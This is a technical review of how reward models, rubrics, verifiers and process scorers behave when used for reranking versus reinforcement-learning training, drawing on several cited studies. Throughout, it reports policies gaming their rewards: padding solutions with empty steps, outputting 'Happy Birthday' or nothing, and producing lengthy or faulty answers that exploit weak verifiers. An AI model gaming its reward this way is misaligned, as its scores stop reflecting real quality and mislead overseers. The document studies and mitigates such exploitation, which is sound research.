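Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordering about the top tenth of outputs correctly is nearly enough at a moderate KL divergence. By these figures, that is true at about 3 nats but not at 1.3, where the outputs below the top tenth still have 37 percent of the weight. Training puts 63 percent of its weight on the top tenth and best-of-16 puts 81 percent, mostly because their KL divergences differ. If λ is small enough to bring training to 1.84 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16, training puts 82 percent of its weight on the top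 tenth.

Top precision therefore matters for both reranking and training. Reranking always draws its outputs from the same policy, but training changes the policy, and with it the outputs that the scorer most needs to rank correctly. Once a policy has become as good as best-of-16 sampling from its starting point, the top tenth of its outputs corresponds to the top 0.7 percent of the starting policy's. A test set of 1,000 outputs from the starting policy would contain only about seven of that quality, far too few to show whether the scorer can rank them.

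The errors can probably be worse than the theorem implies. In the example, reversing the top tenth leaves the long-run win rate at 90 percent or higher, because even the worst output in that group is better than 90 percent of the starting policy's outputs. But real scorers sometimes give their highest scores to terrible outputs, like the peculiar wrong answer above.

### Rubrics that separate excellent from good

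Zhang and colleagues tested how much the top region matters by training Qwen3-8B-Base, a small language model, with GRPO and rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model checked the policy's outputs against each criterion. To improve a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared two responses from other models and added criteria that distinguished them. One new criterion, for a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, required the response to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

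The researchers varied the quality and number of responses used for these comparisons. The table shows the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs from a stronger model (high-reward pairs) and from the starting model (low-reward pairs). It also shows the trained policy's win rate against the stronger model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
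|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on 4 great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50 percent doesn't mean the rubric was worse than guessing. Compared with a good pair, a great pair improved accuracy on high-reward pairs, lowered it slightly on low-reward pairs, and produced a better policy, which fits the theory. The last two rows fit less well, because more diverse responses gave better policies despite slightly lower accuracy on high-reward pairs.

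GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline began much later.

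### Better verifiers and incomplete rubrics

A good rubric still needs a verifier that applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using the same rubrics with either a weak or a strong verifier. A panel of three leading models provided reference verdicts. On the starting policy's outputs, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

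During training with the weak verifier, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to mark as satisfied. That share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

The high starting values don't by themselves establish exploitation, because a random verifier error also looks like a newly satisfied criterion. The share could also rise because the policy is running out of real improvements. The HealthBench results are clearer evidence. The medical policy's score peaked at step 200 under the weak verifier and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score under the strong verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint.

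Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak verifier made about seven times as many. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so the policy mostly found more ways to exploit weaknesses that were there from the start.

The strong verifier solved only part of the problem. After the medical run with this verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

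Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. A longer answer with more claims can meet more of the inclusion criteria, even if some claims are false. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, at 76 to 22 percent, so the steady improvement on that benchmark may partly reflect the same bias. Best-of-n would also favour longer answers under such a rubric, but it can't return an answer longer than the longest one sampled from the original policy.

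*Rubric Dropout* found a similar peak and decline when training Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent by step 600. By then, every science answer ran to the maximum length, with repeated headings and lists of placeholders.

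Yang and colleagues tried to slow this decline by dropping a random selection of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all outputs to a prompt. They wanted to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger model's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Peak scores changed little in medicine and rose by 2.3 points in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all criteria were used. They ran each condition only once.

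Randomly omitting rubric criteria doesn't improve reranking. If each criterion has the same chance of being kept, averaging the weighted sums over many selections ranks outputs exactly as the full rubric does, and a single selection only adds noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that in training this noise mainly slows learning from outputs whose advantage depends on a single criterion, though they treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

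They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's outputs differ most. It ended with an average medical score of 27.0 percent, below the 28.2 percent for ordinary training. Razin and colleagues found that variation in the scores helps a policy learn quickly. However, the policy can learn a verifier's errors just as quickly.

### Retraining on fresh outputs

Developers can follow the moving policy by collecting new labels on its outputs and retraining the scorer. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a training run into k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d and starting with a new scorer. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gain in true reward increases by

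β · d · log k.

Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one round at the distance where one round would peak. This estimate is optimistic because each new scorer may be worse than the first, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

Ackermann and colleagues avoid the cost of new labels by reweighting the old ones. They multiply the training loss for each labelled pair by

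[π_new(y₁|x) · π_new(y₂|x)] / [π_old(y₁|x) · π_old(y₂|x)].

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each output in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. The reward model then fits best on the outputs the new policy writes most often. The method improved on standard PPO and DPO in summarisation and chat. But reweighting can't show how people would judge a trick that appears in none of the labelled pairs. The weights can also become extreme as the policies diverge, which makes the estimate unreliable. Developers may then have to flatten them.

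A reranker needs less of this maintenance because its policy doesn't change. If the original labels came from that policy, reweighting has no effect because all the weights are 1. New labels can still help best-of-n at large n, especially labels on the highest-scoring outputs, which are rare in an ordinary sample.

Fresh outputs should also come from the policy being trained. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from other models to the training data of a Bradley-Terry reward model, but this did not help it guide their policy. They note that others have succeeded with much larger collections. Such responses were more useful with their rubrics because each criterion named a specific feature of a good answer.

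### Ensembles and bounded scores

An ensemble combines several scorers, for example by taking the lowest score each output receives. With that method, a bad output gets a high score only if every scorer overrates it. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles for estimating a scorer's uncertainty. Ensembles can help reranking as well as training because they change the order of the outputs, but they fail when the scorers share a mistake. If five scorers each have a 10 percent chance of overrating an output, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent and 1 in 10 if they always err together.

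Bounding the scores limits how much one scoring error can change the policy. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal policy would give the peculiar wrong answer 94 percent of the time if it scored 10, but 0.2 percent of the time if it scored 1. A bound doesn't stop exploitation in a long training run, however. The rubric rewards in both 2026 studies lay between 0 and 1, and the policies still exploited them.

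Bounding the scores with a smooth increasing curve, such as a sigmoid, has no effect on best-of-n because it leaves the order unchanged. A hard cap can change the result by creating ties. If it reduces every score above 0.99 to 0.99, the peculiar answer ties with the correct ones. Choosing at random among the top scorers then returns the peculiar answer in only about 0.3 percent of cases, even at very large n, and training on the capped scores has the same limit. It is hard to know where to put the cap, because one that is too low makes good answers tie with mediocre ones.

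Pessimism can also help with both reranking and training. The reranking algorithm of Huang and colleagues applies a penalty based on the squared change in each output's probability. A related training method, χPO, uses the same kind of penalty, which makes it harder for a small difference in score to turn a rare output into the usual one.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping saves the policy as it was when the true reward peaked, without changing the scorer. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect. The penalty made the policy settle sooner but did not change the true reward at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

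The training score can't show when to stop training. In both of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier runs, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint, long after the panel's score had peaked. Grading each checkpoint with the panel would work but requires many calls to large models, so the researchers looked for a signal in the policy. At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the rubric and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts, then compared the probability the policy assigned to these answers with and without the rubric in context. The smaller the difference, the more the policy behaves without the rubric as it would with it.

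This measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. The best checkpoint by this measure was always within 100 steps of the best by the panel's score. It can't detect flaws in the rubric, because its standard is the policy's reading of that rubric.

The reranking equivalent of early stopping is a limit on n, the number of candidate outputs. Developers can choose this limit with a small set of trusted labels and lower it later without retraining anything. If they train a policy past its peak, they can only go back if they saved an earlier checkpoint.

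## Do scorers that guide search step by step also work as training rewards?

A process scorer rates each step of a solution, so developers can use it to choose which unfinished solutions to continue, or to reward the policy after every step instead of only at the end. Process scorers have worked more reliably in search than in training. When training with them fails, either the scorer rates steps incorrectly or the algorithm combines reasonable scores badly, and these problems need different fixes.

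### Comparing unfinished solutions

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a beam search that keeps a set of partial solutions, called the beam, and has the policy write several possible next steps for each. With a beam of four and three candidates each, the scorer rates twelve extended solutions and the search keeps the four highest-scoring ones. Only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-n, but the scorer has to correctly rank solutions that may have taken quite different approaches.

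An obvious way to compare unfinished solutions is by their value, the probability that the policy will reach the correct answer from that point. A correct step can lower this value. For example, multiplying out a long product may be valid algebra but leave forty terms, where the policy will probably make a mistake.

Even exact values are not ideal for search, because they measure the chance of success if the policy finishes the solution without further search. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises a different solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. If the search can keep only one and ranks them by value, it keeps the first. Setlur and colleagues argue that choosing by value alone commits the search too early, so they add a bonus for progress, the change in the chance of success that a step produces. The bonus would be a mistake if the policy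 were about to finish alone, but it keeps the beam more varied while there are still steps to choose. On the MATH benchmark, beam search with their scorer was more than 8 percent more accurate than best-of-n with an outcome scorer, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient.

Trying more candidates at each step brings limited gains. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that, in one setting with a beam of four, accuracy on MATH500 was 68.8 percent with four candidates per solution, 70.5 percent with eight and 70.0 percent with twelve.

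### How small errors compound

A search that only moves forward can't return to a partial solution it has dropped. If each step has a 98 percent chance of keeping one that can still lead to a correct answer, the search still has one 67 percent of the time after 20 steps, but only 13 percent after 100.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse how errors accumulate when the search samples each step at random, guided by the scores. The aim is to draw outputs from

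π\*(y) ∝ π(y) · τ(y),

where τ(y) might be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Let V be the average of τ over the policy's completions of an unfinished solution. If the search picks each next step with probability proportional to π(step) · V(solution so far + step), it samples from the target exactly. A trained scorer supplies only an estimate of V.

In their first example, the policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The scorer is exact except that it overrates any unfinished string ending in a, say by 10 percent. The search then picks the letter a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters, the bias is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters, the average string contains 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many, so the search produces almost none of the strings it should.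 In general, the distortion grows with the square root of the length. Every string is still correct because the scorer gives zero to anything containing c, so the bias here changes the mix of outputs but not their accuracy.

Their second example is a scorer whose scores lag one step behind. Its score for an unfinished solution reflects everything except the newest step, so all candidates for that step get the same score. A forward-only search therefore does no better than the unguided policy. The scores do distinguish good choices from bad ones one step later, but by then the search can't undo its choice.

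The remedy of Rohatgi and colleagues, called VGB, lets the search delete steps. At each point it chooses between adding a step and removing the last one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- add a step: π(step) · score(solution so far + step)
- go back: score(solution so far)

If an unfinished solution scores 0.6 but its continuations average only 0.1, the search goes back with probability 0.6/0.7, or 86 percent. If the continuations also average 0.6, the search is equally likely to go forward or back. The algorithm also pauses at random half the time, which the proof requires.

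The method works because, in the long run, the search moves from a partial solution to its extension as often as it moves back. Multiplying each weight by the policy's probability of writing the search's current text gives π(longer text) · score(longer text) in both directions along that link. A finished output has only one link, leading back, so the search visits it in proportion to π(y) · score(y). If the final score is exact, this is the target distribution. Mistakes in the intermediate scores affect only how long the search takes to reach it.

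If every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves needed for a solution of H steps grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. The search must be rerun when it stops at an unfinished solution, which brings the total to about H³. Sampling whole outputs until one is correct can take exponentially long. But the exact result requires an exact final check, which a user with an unsolved maths problem doesn't have. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for search without that check.

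Their experiments were small and measured how closely the outputs matched the target distribution. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the right mix of lengths better than forward-only sampling (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2), and the methods were about equal on two other measures. In most cases, the improvements required extra computation.

### Why summed step scores reward length

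Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, which suits games where points accumulate. But most process scores are positive, so adding a step usually raises the total.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in an early experiment. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on maths problems, first with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer, and then with a learned scorer's scores added to that reward. To label steps for the process scorer, they had a larger model try to finish each partial solution eight times, and counted the latest step as correct if any attempt succeeded. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and with ordinary sampling.

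| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correctness only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Correctness and outcome scorer | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Correctness and process scorer (after one epoch) | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| The same with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| The same with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| The same with Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The outcome scorer made no difference, probably because it only estimated correctness, which the answer checker already measured. The process scorer made the policy worse than it was before training. The policy learned to pad its solutions with short steps that contributed nothing. One solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and continued with single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution earned 146.42.

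The step "Understand pattern" leaves the problem as solvable as before, so the labelling rule counts it as correct and its high score is not really an error. The mistake is rewarding the same chance of success at every step.

The table shows what three solutions to one problem would earn from their process scores under four rules, the last three of which are explained below. The first solution is correct and has five steps, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The second is the same solution with ten empty steps added in the middle, each scoring 0.9. The third has twenty empty steps, each also scoring 0.9, and never reaches an answer.

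| Solution | Sum | Clip (η = 0.9) | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 4.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Correct, ten empty steps added | 13.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Twenty empty steps, no answer | 18.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding 5 for a correct answer makes the sums 9.4, 18.4 and 18.0. The solution without an answer gets almost twice as much reward as the concise correct one.

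### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways of removing the incentive to add steps. Clip replaces the score r_k of step k with

min(r_k − η, 0).

Any step that scores at least η earns nothing, and a weaker one incurs a penalty. Extra steps can therefore never raise the total.

Delta pays for differences between neighbouring scores. In a solution of K steps, it gives

- r_k − r_(k+1) to each step before the second-to-last
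- r_(K−1) to the second-to-last step
- 0 to the last step, where the reward for correctness takes over.

Delta gives a step a lower reward when the next step scores higher, but this doesn't lower the credit the step receives. The algorithm credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, and the later scores cancel in that sum. If the first three of four steps score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, Delta gives the four steps rewards of −0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 0. The sums from each step onwards are 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, so each of the first three steps gets credit equal to its own score, however many steps come later.

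Simpler corrections worked less well. Standardising the process scores only delayed the decline, and greedy accuracy still fell from 29.7 percent after two epochs to 12.4 percent after five. Dividing the scores by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty per step, could still give some artificially repetitive solutions higher scores than the originals.

Clip and Delta together raised greedy accuracy by 0.9 points over training on correctness alone, which could be chance in a single run. The gain in sampling accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.8 points, but it is more convincing because it appeared in all six models tested. The two fixes prevented the collapse, but the process scorer added little to a reward that already checked the answer. In the three solutions above, neither Clip nor Delta would rank the empty solution below the correct one without the reward for correctness.

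### Paying for progress

Setlur and colleagues changed what the scores measure. Their reward for a step is the progress it makes:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

An empty step makes no progress, so it earns no reward. The progress of all the steps adds up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, so padding cannot push the total above 1. Training adds this reward for progress to the usual reward for a correct answer.

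A step's chance of success depends on which policy continues from it, and Setlur and colleagues call that policy the prover. Using the policy being trained as its own prover adds nothing, because the policy gradient already compares each step with the policy's average result from that point. A very weak or very strong prover can't distinguish good steps from bad, because the weak one fails and the strong one succeeds whatever the step.

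A prover of intermediate strength can magnify the differences. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10 to 20 percent. If a prover gets four attempts and needs only one to succeed, its chance rises from 34 to 59 percent, a gain of 25 points. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97 to 99.9 percent, a gain of only 3 points.

In their theorem, the guaranteed improvement increases with the variance of the prover's progress scores over the steps the policy might take, and decreases if those scores conflict with the policy's own advantages. Razin and colleagues found much the same for whole outputs, where variance and accuracy together predicted the gain in true reward.

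In training runs with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 percent and cut the number of samples needed by a factor of five to six. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, although both soon overtook it. When the researchers instead rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem, so rephrasing scores highly without helping.

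Scoring progress therefore improved both search and training, so process scorers are not limited to search. However, the best prover differed between the two sets of experiments. In search with the 2-billion-parameter policy, the prover with four attempts beat those with two and 32.

### Taking the minimum

Rerankers rarely add up step scores and more often rate a solution by its worst step, since one mistake can ruin a proof even if the rest is good. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to training. Its method, PURE, assigns the lowest step score as credit to the worst step and every step before it, and gives later steps no credit.

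In the following example a solution goes wrong at its third step. This scorer gives negative scores to steps that it considers wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2. Outlines a plan | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3. Miscalculates | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Continues from the wrong result | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

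When the step scores are summed, even the miscalculation earns positive credit, and the preliminary steps earn the largest rewards. Cheng and colleagues saw policies learn to plan at length without solving anything. In practice, they approximate the minimum by weighting each score r in proportion to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and summing the weighted scores, so existing training code doesn't need to change.

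Their experiment separates the two explanations for failure better than any other here, because it used one scorer with both rules. The scorer was a good reranker, reaching 62.6 percent on MATH when it chose among 1,024 answers per problem, compared with 57.4 percent for a majority vote and 42.4 percent for single answers. When it was used as a reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with no answer checker, and the algorithm summed its scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the policy's average over five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. When the algorithm used the minimum instead of the sum, the same scorer raised the average to 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from training on correct answers alone. Process rewards also needed only about 30 percent as many steps to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500.

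The way of combining scores therefore caused the early collapse. A later failure, around step 270, had a different cause. Accuracy fell sharply while the process reward kept rising, and something similar happened in every run that relied on process scores alone. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to return nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores can't help when the output's only step scores well.

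### Faults in the scorer

The most direct way to correct for a faulty scorer is to add some independent evidence of correctness. Cheng and colleagues used process scores on every problem and supplied reference answers for a tenth of them, about 800. Training then stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over training on correct answers alone come from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. But the combination also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with the two other starting models.

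Another fix is to phase out the process reward before the policy learns to exploit it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with process rewards for behaviour such as inspecting footage and reflecting on the result. When the weight on these rewards stayed constant, the reward for finishing the task began to fall after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem and preserved the useful habits.

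DeepSeek left process scorers out of large-scale training for its reasoning model R1 and used rules to check answers and format instead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several AI projects, lists the researchers' reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also held that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer to prevent this would complicate the whole pipeline.

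The researchers acknowledged that process scorers can rerank outputs well and help guide search, but thought the benefit in training was too small to justify the extra computation. Their attempt at tree search also failed, partly because the scorer meant to guide it was hard to train. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how their learned reward for helpfulness caused problems in training too. The policy exploited the reward's biases and got worse at complex reasoning.

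DeepSeek's objections concern the scorer and its upkeep, so a better way of calculating rewards from its scores does not answer them. But even if the policy inevitably exploits the scorer, as DeepSeek says, the time this takes can vary widely. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the policy gained almost 10 points before it began to exploit the scorer, and early stopping would have kept that gain.

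### What best-of-n tests miss

Best-of-n accuracy, the usual test for scorers, is poorly suited to finding faulty ones before training. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained scorers on step labels from three sources. One source was the automatic method that Gao and colleagues used, which tries to finish the solution from each step. The Qwen team tested the scorers on best-of-8 over seven benchmarks and on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none.

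| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to finish from each step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The scorers rank in opposite orders on the two tests. However, the best-of-8 differences are small, and most of the one-point range comes from a single benchmark. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely distinguishes these scorers, while the gap on ProcessBench is 16 points. None of the three beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2 percent.

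Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, which become more common as problems get harder. Best-of-n counts these solutions as successes, so a scorer that correctly marks them down may lose accuracy on the test. Most of the public process scorers they examined missed the error in well over half of such solutions. Several also gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears, in more than 40 percent of responses. These scorers had in effect become outcome scorers, which can be adequate for reranking but can't identify which step a policy should change.

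The best way to combine scores also depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, one low score should lower the whole solution's score, so the minimum or the product works well. If each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects the earlier steps. Suppose one solution's chances go from 0.5 to 0.7 to 1.0 and another's from 0.9 to 0.9 to 0.5. The products, 0.35 and 0.41, favour the second solution, although the first is certain to succeed by its last step. In best-of-8 tests, the last score worked best for scorers trained on the results of attempts to finish the solution from each step, while the minimum and the product suited those trained on judgements of whether each step was correct. A poor result may therefore come from a formula that doesn't suit the scores rather than from a poor scorer.

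High accuracy on steps doesn't guarantee a safe reward either. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released with these findings, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, far above other public process scorers of its size. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used it and a scorer from the company Skywork, each as the sole reward, to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. Summing step scores can't have caused this, because the reward was the minimum step score for the Qwen scorer and the last step's score for the Skywork scorer. The policy avoided mistakes by writing very little when trained with the Qwen scorer, and wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning when trained with the Skywork scorer. The test was severe, since a model this small can solve few AIME problems and had little chance of earning its reward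 by solving them.

Tiwari and colleagues also paired solutions with unrelated questions. The Qwen scorer's ratings hardly changed, while Skywork's usually fell by about 0.8. Qwen's insensitivity to the question would seldom matter in reranking, because all the candidates attempt the same question. In training, it could let the policy drift towards correct answers to a different question.

Scorers that perform alike in reranking can differ as training rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) built a scorer without human labels or reference answers. They gave a language model several solutions at once, had it estimate where the first error was in each, and trained the scorer to reproduce those estimates. When used to pick the best of eight solutions, the scorer was competitive with ones trained on human step labels. It was a more robust training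 reward than a supervised scorer trained on the same solutions, which policies quickly learned to exploit. Policies still exploited the unsupervised scorer, but less often and usually less severely. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on its scores gave 4 percent higher accuracy than training on checked answers.

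## Does the best reranker also make the best teacher?

Process scorers that rerank about equally well can differ as training rewards. To test whether this is also true of scorers that rate whole outputs, researchers have to use the same scorers for both reranking and training. Each scorer needs its own training run, so these comparisons include few scorers, and the comparisons have produced different results.

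### Seventeen scorers in both jobs

Malik and colleagues used one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate the outputs for best-of-16 and to serve as the starting policy for PPO. In most of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, a scorer must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing earns 25 percent. Across 113 scorers, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven sets of tasks, including maths, programming and factual questions.

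The table shows ten of the 17 scorers the researchers also used in PPO. Tulu and Skywork are two collections of preference data, and "flipped" means the researchers deliberately reversed preference labels.

| Scorer's base model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
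| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average over different tasks, so only comparisons within a column make sense. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

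The three best rerankers of the 17 all had Llama 8B Instruct as their base model. When used as rewards in training, they raised the policy's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The third-worst reranker, which had a benchmark score of 49.8, raised it by 6.1 points.

Best-of-16 and PPO results correlate at only 0.18 across 16 of the 17 scorers. Adding the scorer in the last row, which did very badly at both jobs, raises the correlation to 0.85, so the higher figure is weak evidence that good rerankers are good teachers. Among the 15 scorers with benchmark scores above 40, the benchmark score correlates at 0.66 with best-of-16 results and at −0.31 with PPO results. The benchmark is therefore useful for ruling out scorers that are bad for both uses, but not for finding the best teacher among the rest. Other accuracy benchmarks would have been no more useful, since the three Llama-based scorers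 also scored highest on the original RewardBench and the similar RM-Bench.

PPO results may also have reached a ceiling on these tasks, which would hide real differences between scorers. Policies trained with nine scorers, whose benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Training with DPO on the Tulu preference data, without a separate scorer, gave 60.3.

Reranking can reach a ceiling too. When Malik and colleagues generated outputs with stronger models, so many of the 16 outputs were correct that the choice of scorer mattered less. They therefore used the weaker Tulu model. They also reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so a scorer that the policy soon learned to exploit would still be judged by the policy's best result.

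### Six scorers that kept almost the same order

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between the two uses. Each item in their benchmark pairs two good answers to a user's question, only one of which addresses what that user cares about. They used six public reward models to pick the best of 16 answers by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and then to train that model with PPO. A larger model judged the results against each user's criteria.

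| Scorer | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |

The six scorers rank in the same order for reranking and for training, except that two Skywork models swap places. The Spearman rank correlation is 0.94, and fewer than one in 100 random orderings would agree this closely.

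However, the gap between the best and worst scorers was more than five times as large after PPO as in reranking. Every scorer improved on the untrained model's average of 0.136 when used for reranking, but two made the model worse when used as rewards. Some PPO results were also erratic. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B as the reward scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. The researchers trained without a KL penalty.

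Ma and colleagues instead emphasise that their benchmark predicts performance in both uses better than earlier tests of personalisation do, but the evidence is weak. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and performance was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and with only six scorers neither figure is distinguishable from zero. InternLM2-1.8B had by far the lowest accuracy but came second in both uses. The researchers report narrow confidence intervals for each scorer's accuracy, but these reflect the number of test questions, not scorers.

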